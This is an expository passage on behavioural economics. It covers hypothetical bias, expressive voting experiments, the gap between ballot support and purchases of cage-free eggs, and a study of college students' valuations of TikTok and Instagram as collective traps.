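Hypothetical bias is the tendency to say one would pay more when no payment will follow. It was large in Tiede's climate experiment, where about nine times as many participants promised a donation as made one. It was smaller in other settings. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) pooled experiments that compared real and hypothetical payments and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about 3 on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated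 Preference Valuation*, found a median factor of only 1.35, though a few very large exaggerations raised the average.

These factors matter most when the claimed benefit is close to the cost. A household that says clean air is worth 1,000 may really value it at 740, or at 330 if it exaggerates threefold. Either value justifies a ban that costs the household 200. A household that says 250 may really value clean air at 185, and would then be better off without the ban.

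Votes show the same bias. In *Are Hypothetical Referenda Incentive Compatible?* (1997), Ronald Cummings and colleagues asked groups to vote on whether every member should pay $10 toward a public cause. About 45 percent voted yes when the vote was hypothetical and about 27 percent when it was real. But when Christian Vossler and colleagues (2003) compared a survey in Corvallis, Oregon, with the city's actual referendum on buying open space, the results matched once the researchers counted undecided respondents as opponents. People in Corvallis were about to vote on the measure, so they had more reason to think about what it would cost them.

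The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues (1997) took a harsher view of human motives in *In a Very Different Voice*. Each participant assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task earned raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. Sixteen of 20 participants gave themselves the raffle task, although only one of the 20 later called this the most moral choice. The researchers then gave another group a coin and mentioned that most people considered a toss the fairest method. About half tossed it in private, and around nine in ten of those ended up with the better task. In a follow-up experiment, coin tossers who sat facing a mirror gave themselves the better task only half the time.

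Many of these participants evidently wanted to appear fair, at least to themselves, without giving up the better task. Endorsing a rule lets people do much the same. But a participant who gave away the better task would have achieved all the fairness at stake, whatever anyone else did, so the choice is good evidence of how much they cared about fairness. A household that gives up its stove gets almost none of the clean air it wants, so its choice is weaker evidence of how much it cares about clean air.

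### What a yes vote costs

Voting may not test sincerity much better than an interview does, because a single ballot has hardly any consequences. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky made this argument about ballots in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). In expressive voting, people vote to affirm a value when their own vote is very unlikely to decide the outcome. Brennan and the economist James Buchanan had earlier compared this to cheering at a match, where the crowd shows its loyalty without expecting to decide the game.

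Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, call Brennan and Lomasky's account the low-cost theory. A voter weighs the satisfaction of voting for a good cause, which doesn't depend on the result, against the harm the result would do them, multiplied by the chance that their vote brings it about. Suppose a rule would cost a voter $100 more than it is worth to them:

| Chance that this vote decides | Expected cost of voting yes |
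|---|---|
| Certain | $100 |
| 1 in 4 | $25 |
| 1 in 100 | $1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 cent |
| 1 in 60 million | 0.0002 cents |

The last row uses an estimate that Tyran and Wagner cite for the 2008 American presidential election. A chance of 1 in 10,000 would be realistic in a town of 100,000 voters who think all yes totals between 45,000 and 55,000 are equally likely, because one vote matters in only one of those roughly 10,000 totals. The expected cost of voting yes is then so small that a faint wish to feel public-spirited is enough to explain it.

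The sums are tiny for sincere supporters too. If one vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, a household that gains 800 from the stove ban has 8 cents at stake in its vote, and one that cares nothing for clean air and would lose 200 has 2 cents. A good feeling worth 3 cents from voting yes would turn the second household into a yes voter, and annoyance with the mayor worth 9 cents would turn the first into a no voter. Expressive voting can therefore hide support as well as inflate it. Tyran and Wagner mention reports that some people who voted to leave the European Union in protest said after the Brexit referendum that they would have voted to remain if they had thought leaving could win.

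A voter who cares only about the result votes the same way however likely their vote is to decide it, because a lower chance reduces the expected gains and losses in the same proportion. So if support for a costly rule falls as each vote becomes more likely to decide the result, some of that support was expressive, meaning that people voted for the rule to show approval rather than to bring it about.

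### Experiments that change the odds

In *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, Tyran (2002) gave 220 people in classrooms about $10 each and had them vote on a proposal to donate the money to charity. In one version, if the proposal passed, everyone had to donate, even those who had voted no. A participant who was sure of the outcome could therefore vote yes without changing what they paid. In the other version, only yes voters paid if it passed. Tyran asked participants how they expected the others to vote, and varied the share of votes needed to pass from 1 to 99 percent.

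Participants were more likely to vote yes when they expected others to, but no more likely when they expected their vote to cost them nothing. Tyran and Wagner interpret this as bandwagon voting, a wish to be on the winning side. It also resembles conditional cooperation in public goods games, and the results fit either explanation.

Expectations are a rough guide to the odds, so other researchers set the odds themselves. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, let one randomly chosen voter's ballot decide for the whole group. If ten people vote, each has a 1 in 10 chance of deciding. The 104 participants included some who couldn't vote. Voters chose between an option that paid voters more and one that was fairer and produced more money in total, or they could abstain and save a small fee. The chance of deciding ranged from 9 percent to 100 percent. As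 it fell, those who voted chose the fair option more often, as the low-cost theory predicts, but fewer than half of them chose it.

The clearest indication of the effect's size comes from an experiment by Moses Shayo and Alon Harel (2012), which Tyran and Wagner describe. Voters divided $50 within a group. Among those with money at stake, 29 percent chose an equal split when their chance of deciding the outcome was 24 percent, and 40 percent did when it was 0.01 percent. This 11-point difference is only weakly significant. Even at the lower chance, when voting for the equal split cost them almost nothing on average, 60 percent didn't do so. A selfish person's careless vote can look generous, so Shayo and Harel included a third option that was no better for the voter and worse for everyone else, to see how many people were just being careless.

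Other results are mixed. Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad (2014) had 459 participants vote on whether to equalize their group's money, and support didn't change with the odds that a single vote would decide the outcome. In their survey, Tyran and Wagner count two studies that clearly support the low-cost theory, three that support it weakly and four that don't. Tyran was an author of two of the four and one of the three. In a laboratory vote on a charitable donation, Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu (2022) found more yes votes in larger committees and under stricter voting rules, both of which make a single vote less likely to be decisive.

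In *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (2022) gave 574 Swedish students a choice between 63 kronor, about $7.50, and 20 doses of measles vaccine for UNICEF. Of those who decided alone, 21.1 percent chose the money. Of those who voted in groups of 49, where the majority's choice applied to everyone, 21.4 percent did. If the low chance of casting the deciding vote made people much more generous, far fewer voters should have chosen the money. The sample was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about eight percentage points.

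In Hansson and colleagues' second experiment, 704 people in groups of five could take money from funds set aside for four charities. On average they took it from 51 percent of the charities when deciding alone and from 44 percent when voting. The difference is consistent with the low-cost theory, but voters who thought they were likely to decide the result were no more selfish than the others. People may also have voted differently because a vote could save more for the charity. Someone who refuses the money alone gives up 30 tokens to save 30 for the charity, while someone who casts the deciding vote gives up 30 to save 150. A person who cares moderately about the charity may sincerely be willing to make only the second trade. A third experiment, which used the median proposal in place of a majority vote, found no significant difference between voting and deciding alone.

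Expressive voting probably exists, but it doesn't seem strong enough to explain most support for costly rules. If it adds about ten points, it could easily produce a 55 percent majority, but not the 90 percent of workers who voted for compulsory union membership in the Taft-Hartley ballots. The estimate is rough because laboratory sums are small, and a voter who would lose $1,000 under a rule has much more reason to vote differently when the vote counts.

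### "Why not do it yourself?"

People who suspect a rule's supporter of hypocrisy often ask why he doesn't already live by it. The economist Gordon Tullock made the question precise in *The Charity of the Uncharitable* (1971) by comparing a $100 gift to charity with a vote to tax everyone in a group $100 and give the proceeds to the same charity. A majority might vote for the tax even though none of them would make the gift. On the low-cost theory, they do so because voting for the tax costs each of them almost nothing.

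But a sincere person could do the same. Suppose the group has 1,000 members, and one of them values a dollar for the charity at 1 cent of his own money and a dollar lost by another member at half a cent. A gift of $100 is worth $1 to him, so he keeps his money. A tax of $100 on each member raises $100,000, which he values at $1,000. After subtracting his own $100 and about $500 for the other members' losses, he is about $400 better off by his own values. He would vote for the tax even if his vote alone decided it. His refusal to give shows that he cares only a little about the charity, but he never claimed to care more.

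In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen asked whether rich people who believe that justice requires a much more equal society can consistently keep their high incomes in an unequal one. One defense is that a private gift is too small to make society noticeably more equal. Cohen replied that it can still do a great deal for the people who receive it. Other defenses are that equality is the state's job, and that giving alone is a bigger sacrifice than paying a tax that other rich people also pay. If every surgeon in a city pays more tax, for example, they all bid less for the same houses and most can stay where they are, but a surgeon who gives the money away alone may have to move. Cohen took some of these defenses seriously and did not claim to have settled the matter.

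Whether the question casts doubt on a supporter's sincerity depends on what acting alone would achieve by the supporter's own stated values. It casts no doubt on the household in the smoky town, which can't clean the air alone. It does cast doubt on a rich egalitarian who says that a dollar does ten times as much good for a poor family as for him and that their welfare counts as much as his. By his own account, giving away $100 does as much good as $1,000 would do for him, whoever else gives. The question also casts doubt on a factory that causes 60 percent of a lake's pollution and says it would welcome a law, because it could deliver most of the benefit by itself. The factory could still reply that acting alone would raise its costs but not those of its cleaner competitors, and that it would lose its customers to them.

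Even where the argument works, it doesn't prove that the rich egalitarian would vote against the tax, as people who use it tend to assume. He might still vote for it if he has exaggerated how much he cares, lacks the willpower to give, or refuses to do more than his share while others do nothing. A tax, unlike voluntary giving, requires no repeated effort of will. The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1975) even held that it can be right to make people contribute when it would be unreasonable to expect them to do so voluntarily. The argument is therefore a better test of how much someone cares about the good than of whether they support the rule.

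### Six tests, from the easiest to the hardest

All six tests need a cost well below the benefit that people claim. Passing usually tells a researcher more than failing does.

1. State the personal cost. Ask whether people would support the stove ban if it cost their own household 200. Those who pass have at least noticed that the rule would bind them, though their answer is still talk. Those who drop out at a low cost probably wanted a rule for other people. A sincere supporter could fail by disbelieving the figure and assuming the true cost is much higher.

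2. Make the answer secret. If support holds up, people aren't giving it to please an audience. They may still be trying to think well of themselves, as Batson's coin tossers probably were. If support falls in secret, some of it was for show. But a show of hands also reassures people that others are on their side, and Tyran's participants voted yes more often when they expected others to. A sincere supporter who expects to lose may vote no in a secret ballot for that reason.

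3. Use real stakes. The vote should actually move money, or actually impose the rule for a while on a group small enough for researchers to run the experiment. Researchers have even offered students real payments that depended on what happened across a whole campus. Passing rules out hypothetical bias at the sums involved. A sincere supporter may fail because money is short that month, or because they doubt that the researchers will do what they promised.

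4. Give people a real chance of deciding, and vary it. One randomly drawn ballot can decide for everyone, as in Feddersen and colleagues' experiment. If 70 percent support a rule at odds of 1 in 1,000 and 68 percent support it at 1 in 4, hardly any of the support is expressive. If the second figure is 40 percent, much of it was. Someone who sincerely wants the rule might still refuse to impose it on others single-handed, because they think such things should be up to a majority. Tyran and Wagner raise the opposite worry, that sole responsibility could push people toward the ethical choice.

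5. Ask supporters to go first. They might accept the ban a year before everyone else, on a guarantee that it will then bind the whole town. A household that agrees pays 200 for a year of air that is barely cleaner, and few insincere people would do that. Refusing shows very little, because the household could have the later benefit without paying for the first year. A pledge that takes effect only when every household has signed is fairer, since nobody who signs has to act alone. Refusing it is more revealing, though one holdout can block it and a sincere supporter may think that signing is pointless.

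6. Ask again after the rule has taken effect. A vote to keep the ban after two winters comes from people who know what it costs them. It is weaker evidence about their original answer, because Huang's experiment on self-driving cars suggests that a law can itself create approval, and because households that have already scrapped their stoves have little to gain from repeal. Support may also collapse among people who meant every word. If the inspectors never come and half the chimneys still smoke, these households wanted a rule that binds everyone and got one that binds only the honest.

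A researcher who can run only one of these tests should vary the chance that a participant's vote decides the outcome, using real money and secret ballots. This test is the only one that estimates how much of the support is expressive, and no participant has to bear the cost of the rule alone.

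## Comparing how people vote with what they buy

Researchers can seldom put a burdensome rule to a vote and then impose it on thousands of people, but states and cities do so regularly. Sales figures and traffic counts show what people did before the law. The difference between that behavior and the ballot result directly measures a collective action gap only if the rule applies to the people who voted for it, burdens them, and received votes from people who weren't already complying.

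### Hockey helmets

The hockey players in Schelling's essay seem to meet all three conditions. A league rule would bind every player, and since hardly anyone wore a helmet, a majority for the rule would have to include players who went without. The players also have reason to value a rule more than a private decision to wear a helmet, because they care about relative advantage and appearance.

Suppose helmets slow players down a little, so that a bareheaded team beats a helmeted one 55 percent of the time. If both teams go bareheaded, each wins half its games, just as it would if both wore helmets, but the players have less protection.

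Bobby Hull, a Chicago hockey star, gave vanity as the simplest reason for not wearing a helmet. A player who chooses to wear one may look afraid. A compulsory helmet is just as hot and heavy, but it doesn't damage the player's reputation. Baseball batters wear helmets because their league insists on it, and no one thinks they are timid. Schelling adds that motorcyclists probably wear helmets more gladly in states that require them.

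There is less evidence that players would vote for a helmet rule than the example's fame suggests. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) states that they almost always favor it in secret ballots, but Schelling opens with one unnamed player's prediction that nobody would mind. Anyone who relies on the example should find those ballots first. When the National Hockey League required helmets in 1979, it exempted players who had already signed professional contracts, so veterans could favor the rule without having to follow it. Craig MacTavish played without a helmet until he retired in 1997.

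### Ballots and egg sales

The data on cage-free eggs are much better. In 2008, about 63 percent of California voters approved Proposition 2, which banned small cages for laying hens. The economist Jayson Lusk writes in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* that cage-free eggs made up only 5 to 10 percent of the eggs Californians were buying at the time. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate that a dozen cage-free eggs cost about a dollar more than a dozen ordinary white eggs, a premium of 56 percent.

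Ten years later, Proposition 12, which required cage-free housing for every hen whose eggs are sold in the state, also passed with about 63 percent of the vote. Two studies used the same company's store records to estimate the cage-free share of sales in 2018. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, estimates 25 percent, while Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, find 15 percent in the average voting precinct. Economists call the difference between the share of votes and the share of sales the vote–buy gap. Vukina and colleagues also mention an older example, Michigan's 1976 vote for refundable deposits on drink containers.

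| Ballot | Voted yes | Share of sales that already complied |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan 1976, container deposits | 64% | Under 15% for beer, under 25% for soft drinks |
| California 2008, Proposition 2 | 63% | 5–10% |
| California 2018, Proposition 12 | 63% | 15% or 25% |

Proposition 2 told California farmers how to keep their hens, but shoppers could still buy caged eggs from other states until a later law ended those sales in 2015. Someone who voted yes in 2008 might have expected eggs to cost more but had not given up the right to buy cheaper caged ones. Lusk's colleague Glynn Tonsor called the result an unfunded mandate because voters had ordered farmers to supply something that shoppers weren't paying for. Proposition 12 also binds shoppers, including those who voted against it and those who couldn't vote, so it is the better example of an endorsed rule.

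### What totals leave open

If the same people vote and shop, the bottom row of the table implies that some of them vote one way and shop another. Suppose a village has 100 people, all of whom vote and buy eggs. If 63 vote for the ban and 25 buy cage-free eggs, at least 38 vote for the ban and buy caged eggs, even if every cage-free buyer votes yes. In general, if *V* percent of a group vote for a rule and *B* percent already comply, at least *V* − *B* percent support it without complying.

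Only about 12 million of California's roughly 30 million adults voted on Proposition 12, and about 7.5 million of them voted yes, which is a quarter of all adults. By Woolley's count, cage-free eggs also made up a quarter of sales. The totals are therefore consistent with every yes voter buying cage-free eggs and everyone else buying caged ones. That is hard to believe, since it would mean that nobody who skipped the election ever bought a cage-free egg. Market shares also count eggs rather than people, so a family that buys three dozen a week counts for more than a pensioner who buys six.

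Comparing smaller areas helps only a little, because each area has its own non-voters. Vukina and colleagues matched votes to purchases in 18,837 precincts and found an average gap of 47 percentage points. Woolley instead assumes that everyone who bought cage-free eggs or something better, such as pasture-raised, voted yes. These buyers made up about 30 percent of the market, so the other 33 points of the 63 percent yes vote must have come from the 70 percent who bought caged eggs. That means about 47 percent of caged-egg buyers voted for the ban. The true figure is higher if some cage-free buyers voted no, and lower if cage-free buyers were more likely to turn out.

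Vegans can vote for a ban at no cost to themselves, but too few households avoid eggs to explain a gap of this size. WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage free eggs* cites industry research that 94 percent of American households buy eggs.

### Cookies and a vote

The direct remedy is to watch the same person shop and vote. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) did this with real food and money in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*. Each participant chose a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with caged eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Participants then voted on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

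In the basic version, about 80 percent of the people who had picked the caged-egg snack voted to ban it. The gap therefore exists within individuals, at least in a laboratory. The researchers then varied the conditions to find its cause:

- People may not know what they are buying. Clearer labels on the cookies gave this idea some support, but even with them the vote for the ban ran 15 to 20 points above the market share of cage-free snacks.
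- A ban affects more hens than one purchase does. If that is why people vote yes, support should be higher in groups of about fifty than in groups of about five.
- Some of the yes votes may be expressive. This too predicts more support in the larger groups.

The gap was larger in the small groups. Lusk explains in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that this left inconsistent preferences as the remaining explanation, meaning that people may want different things when they vote and when they shop. Vukina and colleagues also found some support for a bandwagon effect. Paul's thesis on the same data, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, however, found no strong support for any of the explanations.

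The experiment is good evidence that the gap exists, but weak evidence against the public-good explanation. A cookie contains a fraction of an egg, so neither group could do much for hens, and 80 percent of caged-egg buyers already voted yes, so support had little room to rise. The ban was also easy to live with because participants could go without a cookie. Depending on the condition, 22 to 43 percent of those who had bought a cookie bought none after the ban. That result matters to egg farmers, but a household can't give up eggs as easily as a snack.

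A survey can cover more people than a lab experiment, but its answers are hypothetical. In *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) asked more than 3,500 people how they would deal with social problems such as hunger, by donating, by supporting a law or both. Most chose a mixture, and close to 20 percent would vote for a law without giving anything themselves. That is far below the lab's 80 percent, but the lab's figure is a share of only the people who had just bought the product in question, while the survey's is a share of all respondents.

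### Support before and after a rule begins

Majority support for a smoking ban in the whole population is almost no evidence of a collective action gap, because non-smokers outnumber smokers and give up nothing. Smokers' answers are more informative. Geoffrey Fong, Andrew Hyland and colleagues (2006) surveyed smokers in Ireland before and after the country banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004.

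| Smokers in Ireland who supported a total ban in | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 43% | 67% |
| Restaurants | 45% | 77% |
| Pubs and bars | 13% | 46% |

Before the law, a large minority of smokers endorsed a ban at work, but very few wanted one in the pub. A researcher looking for a collective action gap among pub smokers in 2003 would have found little sign of one, yet a third of them changed their answer within about a year. The gap doesn't fully explain smokers' support, either. About 46 percent of smokers said the law had made them more likely to quit, so some probably welcomed it as help with their own willpower.

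Stockholm's congestion charge changed opinion in the same direction. Shortly before the trial of the charge, polls showed support below 40 percent. From January to July 2006, the city charged cars entering and leaving its center, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. In September about 53 percent of the city's voters backed keeping the charge, and it became permanent in 2007. Support in polls reached around 70 percent by 2011.

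A yes vote in Stockholm doesn't show that the voter wanted the charge and kept driving. Subway riders get quieter streets for free, while commuters from the suburbs pay and had no vote in the city's referendum. Several surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and most of these went against the charge. To find a gap here, a researcher would have needed to ask people who drove across the boundary before the trial for their views at the time. Jonas Eliasson, a transport economist who worked on the scheme, reported that more than half of the people who had changed their minds believed they had held their new opinion all along, so asking them afterwards would have hidden the change.

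Egg laws have been tested in a different way because their cost can rise suddenly. In February 2025, with bird flu pushing up egg prices, Nevada suspended its cage-free requirement for 120 days. Legislators had both passed and suspended that law, so the suspension shows their worry about prices, not a change of mind among voters. In July 2025 the federal government sued California over its egg rules, arguing that they raised prices and that federal law takes precedence. Such lawsuits, like the one in which a federal judge in May 2025 stopped the federal government from ending New York City's new congestion charge, settle who may make a rule, not whether the people bound by it still want it. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey that did address this, by asking residents of California, Massachusetts and Nevada how much they would need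 to save on eggs before they would vote to lift the ban on eggs from caged hens. The vote was hypothetical, though, so their answers may not match how they would vote in a real election.

### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks economists misunderstand all these cases. In essays from the early 1980s and in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he argued that people want things as consumers and judge things as citizens. He cheerfully admitted buying disposable bottles while urging his state senator to outlaw them. When he asked his students about a plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California, many said they would visit the resort and few said they would visit the wilderness, yet nearly all thought the plan was wrong. For Sagoff, the students' opposition was a judgment about what the country should do with its land, and it would be a category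 mistake to put a price on it in a cost-benefit study, as if it were a stronger desire to be weighed against the desire to ski.

Economists reply that a single ranking explains both choices, as it does for the household that keeps its stove and votes for a ban. A student can rank an untouched valley above a resort, and skiing above staying at home once the resort exists. Vukina and colleagues write this down for eggs. Let λ be the amount a shopper would pay to avoid the harm from one carton of caged eggs, let *d* be the extra price of a cage-free carton, and let *n* be the number of other shoppers who buy caged eggs. Then:

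- the shopper buys cage-free eggs if λ is greater than *d*;
- the shopper supports a ban if λ is greater than *d*/(1 + *n*).

Everyone whose λ lies between these two values buys caged eggs and votes to ban them, without any inconsistency. But with *d* at $1.37 and a million other buyers, anyone who values sparing one carton's worth of hens at even a thousandth of a cent votes yes. The model therefore implies, implausibly, that everyone who votes no cares almost nothing about the hens. This follows from assuming that harm adds up in proportion to the number of cartons, so that a person who would pay one cent to spare one carton's worth of hens would pay $10,000 to spare a million cartons' worth.

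The data in that study don't decide between the two accounts either. Vukina and colleagues found a wider gap where cage-free eggs cost more, as their model predicts. But Sagoff would expect the same, because a higher price reduces cage-free purchases and so widens the gap even if no votes change.

Woolley's better test is whether voters respond to what the ban will cost them. A typical Californian eats about 25 dozen eggs a year. The cage-free premium was $1.06 a dozen, and the median shopper valued the difference at 11 cents, so switching alone would have left that shopper about $24 a year worse off and done almost nothing for the hens. Under the ban, the shopper loses the same $24 but gets cage-free farming for the whole state's eggs. Woolley estimates that the median voter valued the ban at about $20 a year, roughly $17 for the hens' conditions and $2.60 for the eggs themselves. At that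 value, the typical caged-egg buyer would narrowly vote no, which fits the estimate that just under half of those buyers voted yes.

Support for the ban was lower in precincts where it would cost shoppers more. If half the caged-egg buyers in a precinct would otherwise have voted yes, an extra cost of $10 a year would cut that share to between 32 and 35 percent, depending on which of the dissertation's two values is correct. Voters seem to have weighed their own grocery costs rather than setting them aside.

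The estimate depends on correcting for differences between neighborhoods, though. A simple comparison of precincts finds no effect of cost. Woolley argues that neighborhoods with a taste for premium food have both high premiums and many yes voters, which hides the effect. Woolley therefore uses price differences that come from how heavily each supermarket chain stocks cage-free eggs in its other stores. If chains that stock more of these eggs also choose to open where people care about animals, the estimate could reflect those people's views rather than a response to price. The $17 is also what remains after subtracting the private value from the total, so it includes the effect of any votes people cast to express a value.

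The evidence from genetically modified food is mixed. Some people avoid it because they worry about what they themselves eat, and a label lets them act on that worry without a law, so on the economists' account the gap between voting and buying should shrink. Vukina and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Carlsson and colleagues (2007) that found no difference between people's private wish to avoid such food and their willingness to ban it. But the same researchers also found no significant difference for battery cages, where there should be one on that account.

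The cookie experiment supports Sagoff, because group size didn't matter in the way the economists' account predicts. Hansson and colleagues found evidence against him. Their students chose money over vaccines about as often when they voted as when they decided alone. However, voting among strangers in a laboratory may not make people feel like citizens, and Sagoff's objection to the $17 figure would hold even if the estimate were perfect. A voter who thinks caging hens is cruel may not accept that the hens' treatment should depend on what Californians would pay to improve it, and the figure leaves out the hens' own gain.

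## Putting a price on the collective outcome

Woolley had to infer what the egg ban was worth to voters from how support fell as its cost rose. Researchers can also ask people directly what a collective outcome is worth to them, using real payments arranged so that honest answers pay best, a method economists call incentivized elicitation. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) used it to measure how more than 1,000 American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. They asked each user how much money they would want or give up to leave a platform by themselves, and to have everyone leave together. On average, users wanted to be paid to leave by themselves but would have paid to have everyone leave.

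### Two measures of what a product is worth

Let *x* be 1 if a person uses a product and 0 if not, and let *X* be the share of other people who use it. The person's situation is worth *u*(*x*, *X*) in money, before subtracting the product's price *p*. As a reference point, the researchers set *u*(0, 0), the value when nobody uses the product, to zero.

Individual consumer surplus is what a product is worth to a user while everyone else goes on using it:

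individual consumer surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, *X*)

Product market surplus compares the same user's situation with a world in which nobody uses the product:

product market surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p*

For someone who doesn't use the product, the first measure is zero and the second is *u*(0, *X*).

The term *u*(0, *X*) is the non-user externality, the gain or loss that other people's use causes to someone who stays out. Economists usually assume it is zero, in which case individual consumer surplus equals product market surplus. If staying out while everyone else is in costs someone $30, individual consumer surplus is $30 higher than product market surplus, because the first measure includes avoiding that loss as a benefit of the product.

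A person is in a product market trap when their individual consumer surplus is positive but their product market surplus is negative. This can happen only if the non-user externality is negative. Households in the smoky town are in such a trap with their stoves. If the clean town is valued at zero, a household is at −800 when everyone keeps their stoves and at −999.99 when it alone gives its stove up. The stove's individual consumer surplus is the difference, 199.99, and its product market surplus is −800.

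The choice of measure can change the overall judgment of a product. Suppose a campus has 100 students and a free platform. Staying off the platform while others use it costs any student $30 a month. The value of using it is spread evenly across students from −$50 to $50. Students join if using it is worth more than −$30 to them, so 80 join.

| Group | Students | Average gain or loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
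| Users who are glad the platform exists | 50 | $25 | $1,250 |
| Users in the trap | 30 | −$15 | −$450 |
| Non-users | 20 | −$30 | −$600 |
| Everyone | 100 | $2 | $200 |

The usual measure compares each user with a lone non-user and assumes the platform doesn't affect non-users. It puts the platform's value at $3,200, sixteen times the true figure.

Now suppose the company redesigns the platform so that staying off costs $40 instead of $30, without improving it for anyone. Ten more students join, and the usual measure rises to $4,050, while the true total falls to $50. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies therefore have a reason to make it unpleasant not to use their products. Their example is the green bubble that iPhones put around messages from Android phones, which may help sell iPhones by making it embarrassing to have another phone.

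### Three prices from each student

The researchers recruited students in the summer of 2023 through College Pulse, a company that surveys college students. They told the students about a coming study that would pay people to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Students could reactivate their accounts at any time with their content intact, but would lose the payment. To check compliance, the researchers would visit students' profiles and ask for screenshots of their app usage.

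After a practice round about the ride-sharing app Uber, each user of a platform went through three steps:

1. Quitting alone. How much would the student need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks, while the other students at their university kept theirs?
2. Quitting while others are asked to. How much would they need if the researchers had also asked all participating students at the university to deactivate, in return for money?
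3. Switching it off for everyone. One randomly chosen student would decide, anonymously, whether all participating students deactivated, including the chooser, or whether everything stayed as it was. How much would the student pay for the shutdown, or need to be paid to accept it?

The first step measures individual consumer surplus. The second shows how much less a user values the platform when fewer fellow students are on it. The third measures product market surplus, to the extent that a month without the platform on one campus approximates a world without it.

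The researchers told students that they expected 90 percent of participants to comply, and that if they could recruit more than two-thirds of the university, they would carry out either the second or the third step, chosen at random. In the third step, every other student would receive just enough to make them willing to quit, so a chooser who cared about fellow students had no reason to spare them the shutdown. A chooser who thought others lacked self-control might still have imposed it for their own good, but fewer than 1 percent of the written answers to a later question expressed this kind of concern.

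### Why honest answers pay

The pricing method comes from Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak (1964). The computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is higher than the amount the student asked for, the student gets the full offer. If it is lower, there is no deal.

Suppose a student would need at least $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks. If she says $100 and the computer draws $80, she misses a deal that would have left her $25 better off. If she says $30 and the computer draws $40, she can either quit for $15 less than she needs or go back to TikTok and get nothing for her trouble. Saying $55 gets her every deal worth having and no others. The computer sets the payment, so she can't raise it by naming a higher price, and 87 percent of participants answered a question about this correctly.

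Few people know exactly how much they would need to be paid to quit TikTok for a month, so the researchers estimated the amount from a series of choices. They assigned $70 to a student who would quit for $80 but not for $60. The scale ended at $200, so they assigned $210 to anyone who would not quit for that much, and −$10 to anyone who would quit for nothing.

In the third step, the student first chose between a shutdown for everyone and no change, with no money attached to either. A student who chose the shutdown then chose between the shutdown and no change plus, say, $60. Anyone who still chose the shutdown was giving up $60 for it. The researchers therefore measured willingness to pay without asking students to hand over their own money, and people may find it easier to turn down money than to part with it.

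The first two steps couldn't measure negative values this way, because a student who would be happier without TikTok can delete the app for free. A student acting alone can't delete it for everyone, though. To discourage cheating in the third step, the researchers said that the whole shutdown would end if the chooser went back to the platform.

### What the students chose

| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
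|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the final sample | 371 | 235 | 272 |
| Average price for quitting alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Average price if others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Average value of switching it off for everyone | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 | Would need $17 |
| Median value of switching it off for everyone | Would pay $10 | Would need $10 | Would need $30 |
| Users who prefer switching it off for everyone | 60% | 46% | 26% |

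These are the published figures. Some accounts, including Donaldson's UNSW Business School article *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, still give the TikTok figures from an early draft, $59 and $28.

The third column, Maps, covers navigation apps such as Google Maps, which the researchers included because not having one hardly excludes anyone. Users asked for about as much money to give up their navigation app as Instagram users did for Instagram, but on average they also wanted to be paid to let everyone lose it.

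The TikTok result is stronger than the Instagram one. With 371 users, the margin of error on the TikTok average is about $10 either way, so the true average for students like these is very probably negative. Instagram's margin is about $14 either way, so its average of −$6 is compatible with a true value of zero or even slightly above. The median Instagram user wanted $10 to accept the shutdown. The safest reading is that Instagram users were split over the shutdown, with those against it feeling as strongly as those in favor.

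The shares of users who favored the shutdown, 60 percent for TikTok and 46 percent for Instagram, overstate how many are trapped. A trapped user must also want money to quit alone, and 8 percent of TikTok users and 14 percent of Instagram users would have quit for nothing. If all of them also favored the shutdown, the trapped share would be 52 percent for TikTok and 32 percent for Instagram.

Subtracting the first price from the third gives the cost of being the only one left out, about $79 over four weeks for the average TikTok user and $53 for the average Instagram user. Students who didn't use the platforms would have given up an average of $65 to have others switch off TikTok and $39 to have them switch off Instagram. The $39 average comes from only 25 people, since nearly every student used Instagram.

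The second step helps to show which game the students are in. In an assurance game, someone would be glad to stay off the platform once the others had left. But when the researchers told students that everyone else would be asked to leave too, about 70 percent of users still wanted to be paid, and the average price fell by only 29 percent for TikTok and 21 percent for Instagram. For many students, the trap therefore looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would like everyone to leave but would be tempted to go back if everyone did. So Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that helping students coordinate would be enough.

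The evidence for this is incomplete, because offering to pay others doesn't mean they would accept, and the rest of the world would have stayed on the platforms. Instagram users estimated that about 60 percent of their mutual friends there were fellow college students. A student might want to stay on Instagram for the other 40 percent but be happy to leave if those friends left too.

### How much the method may have added

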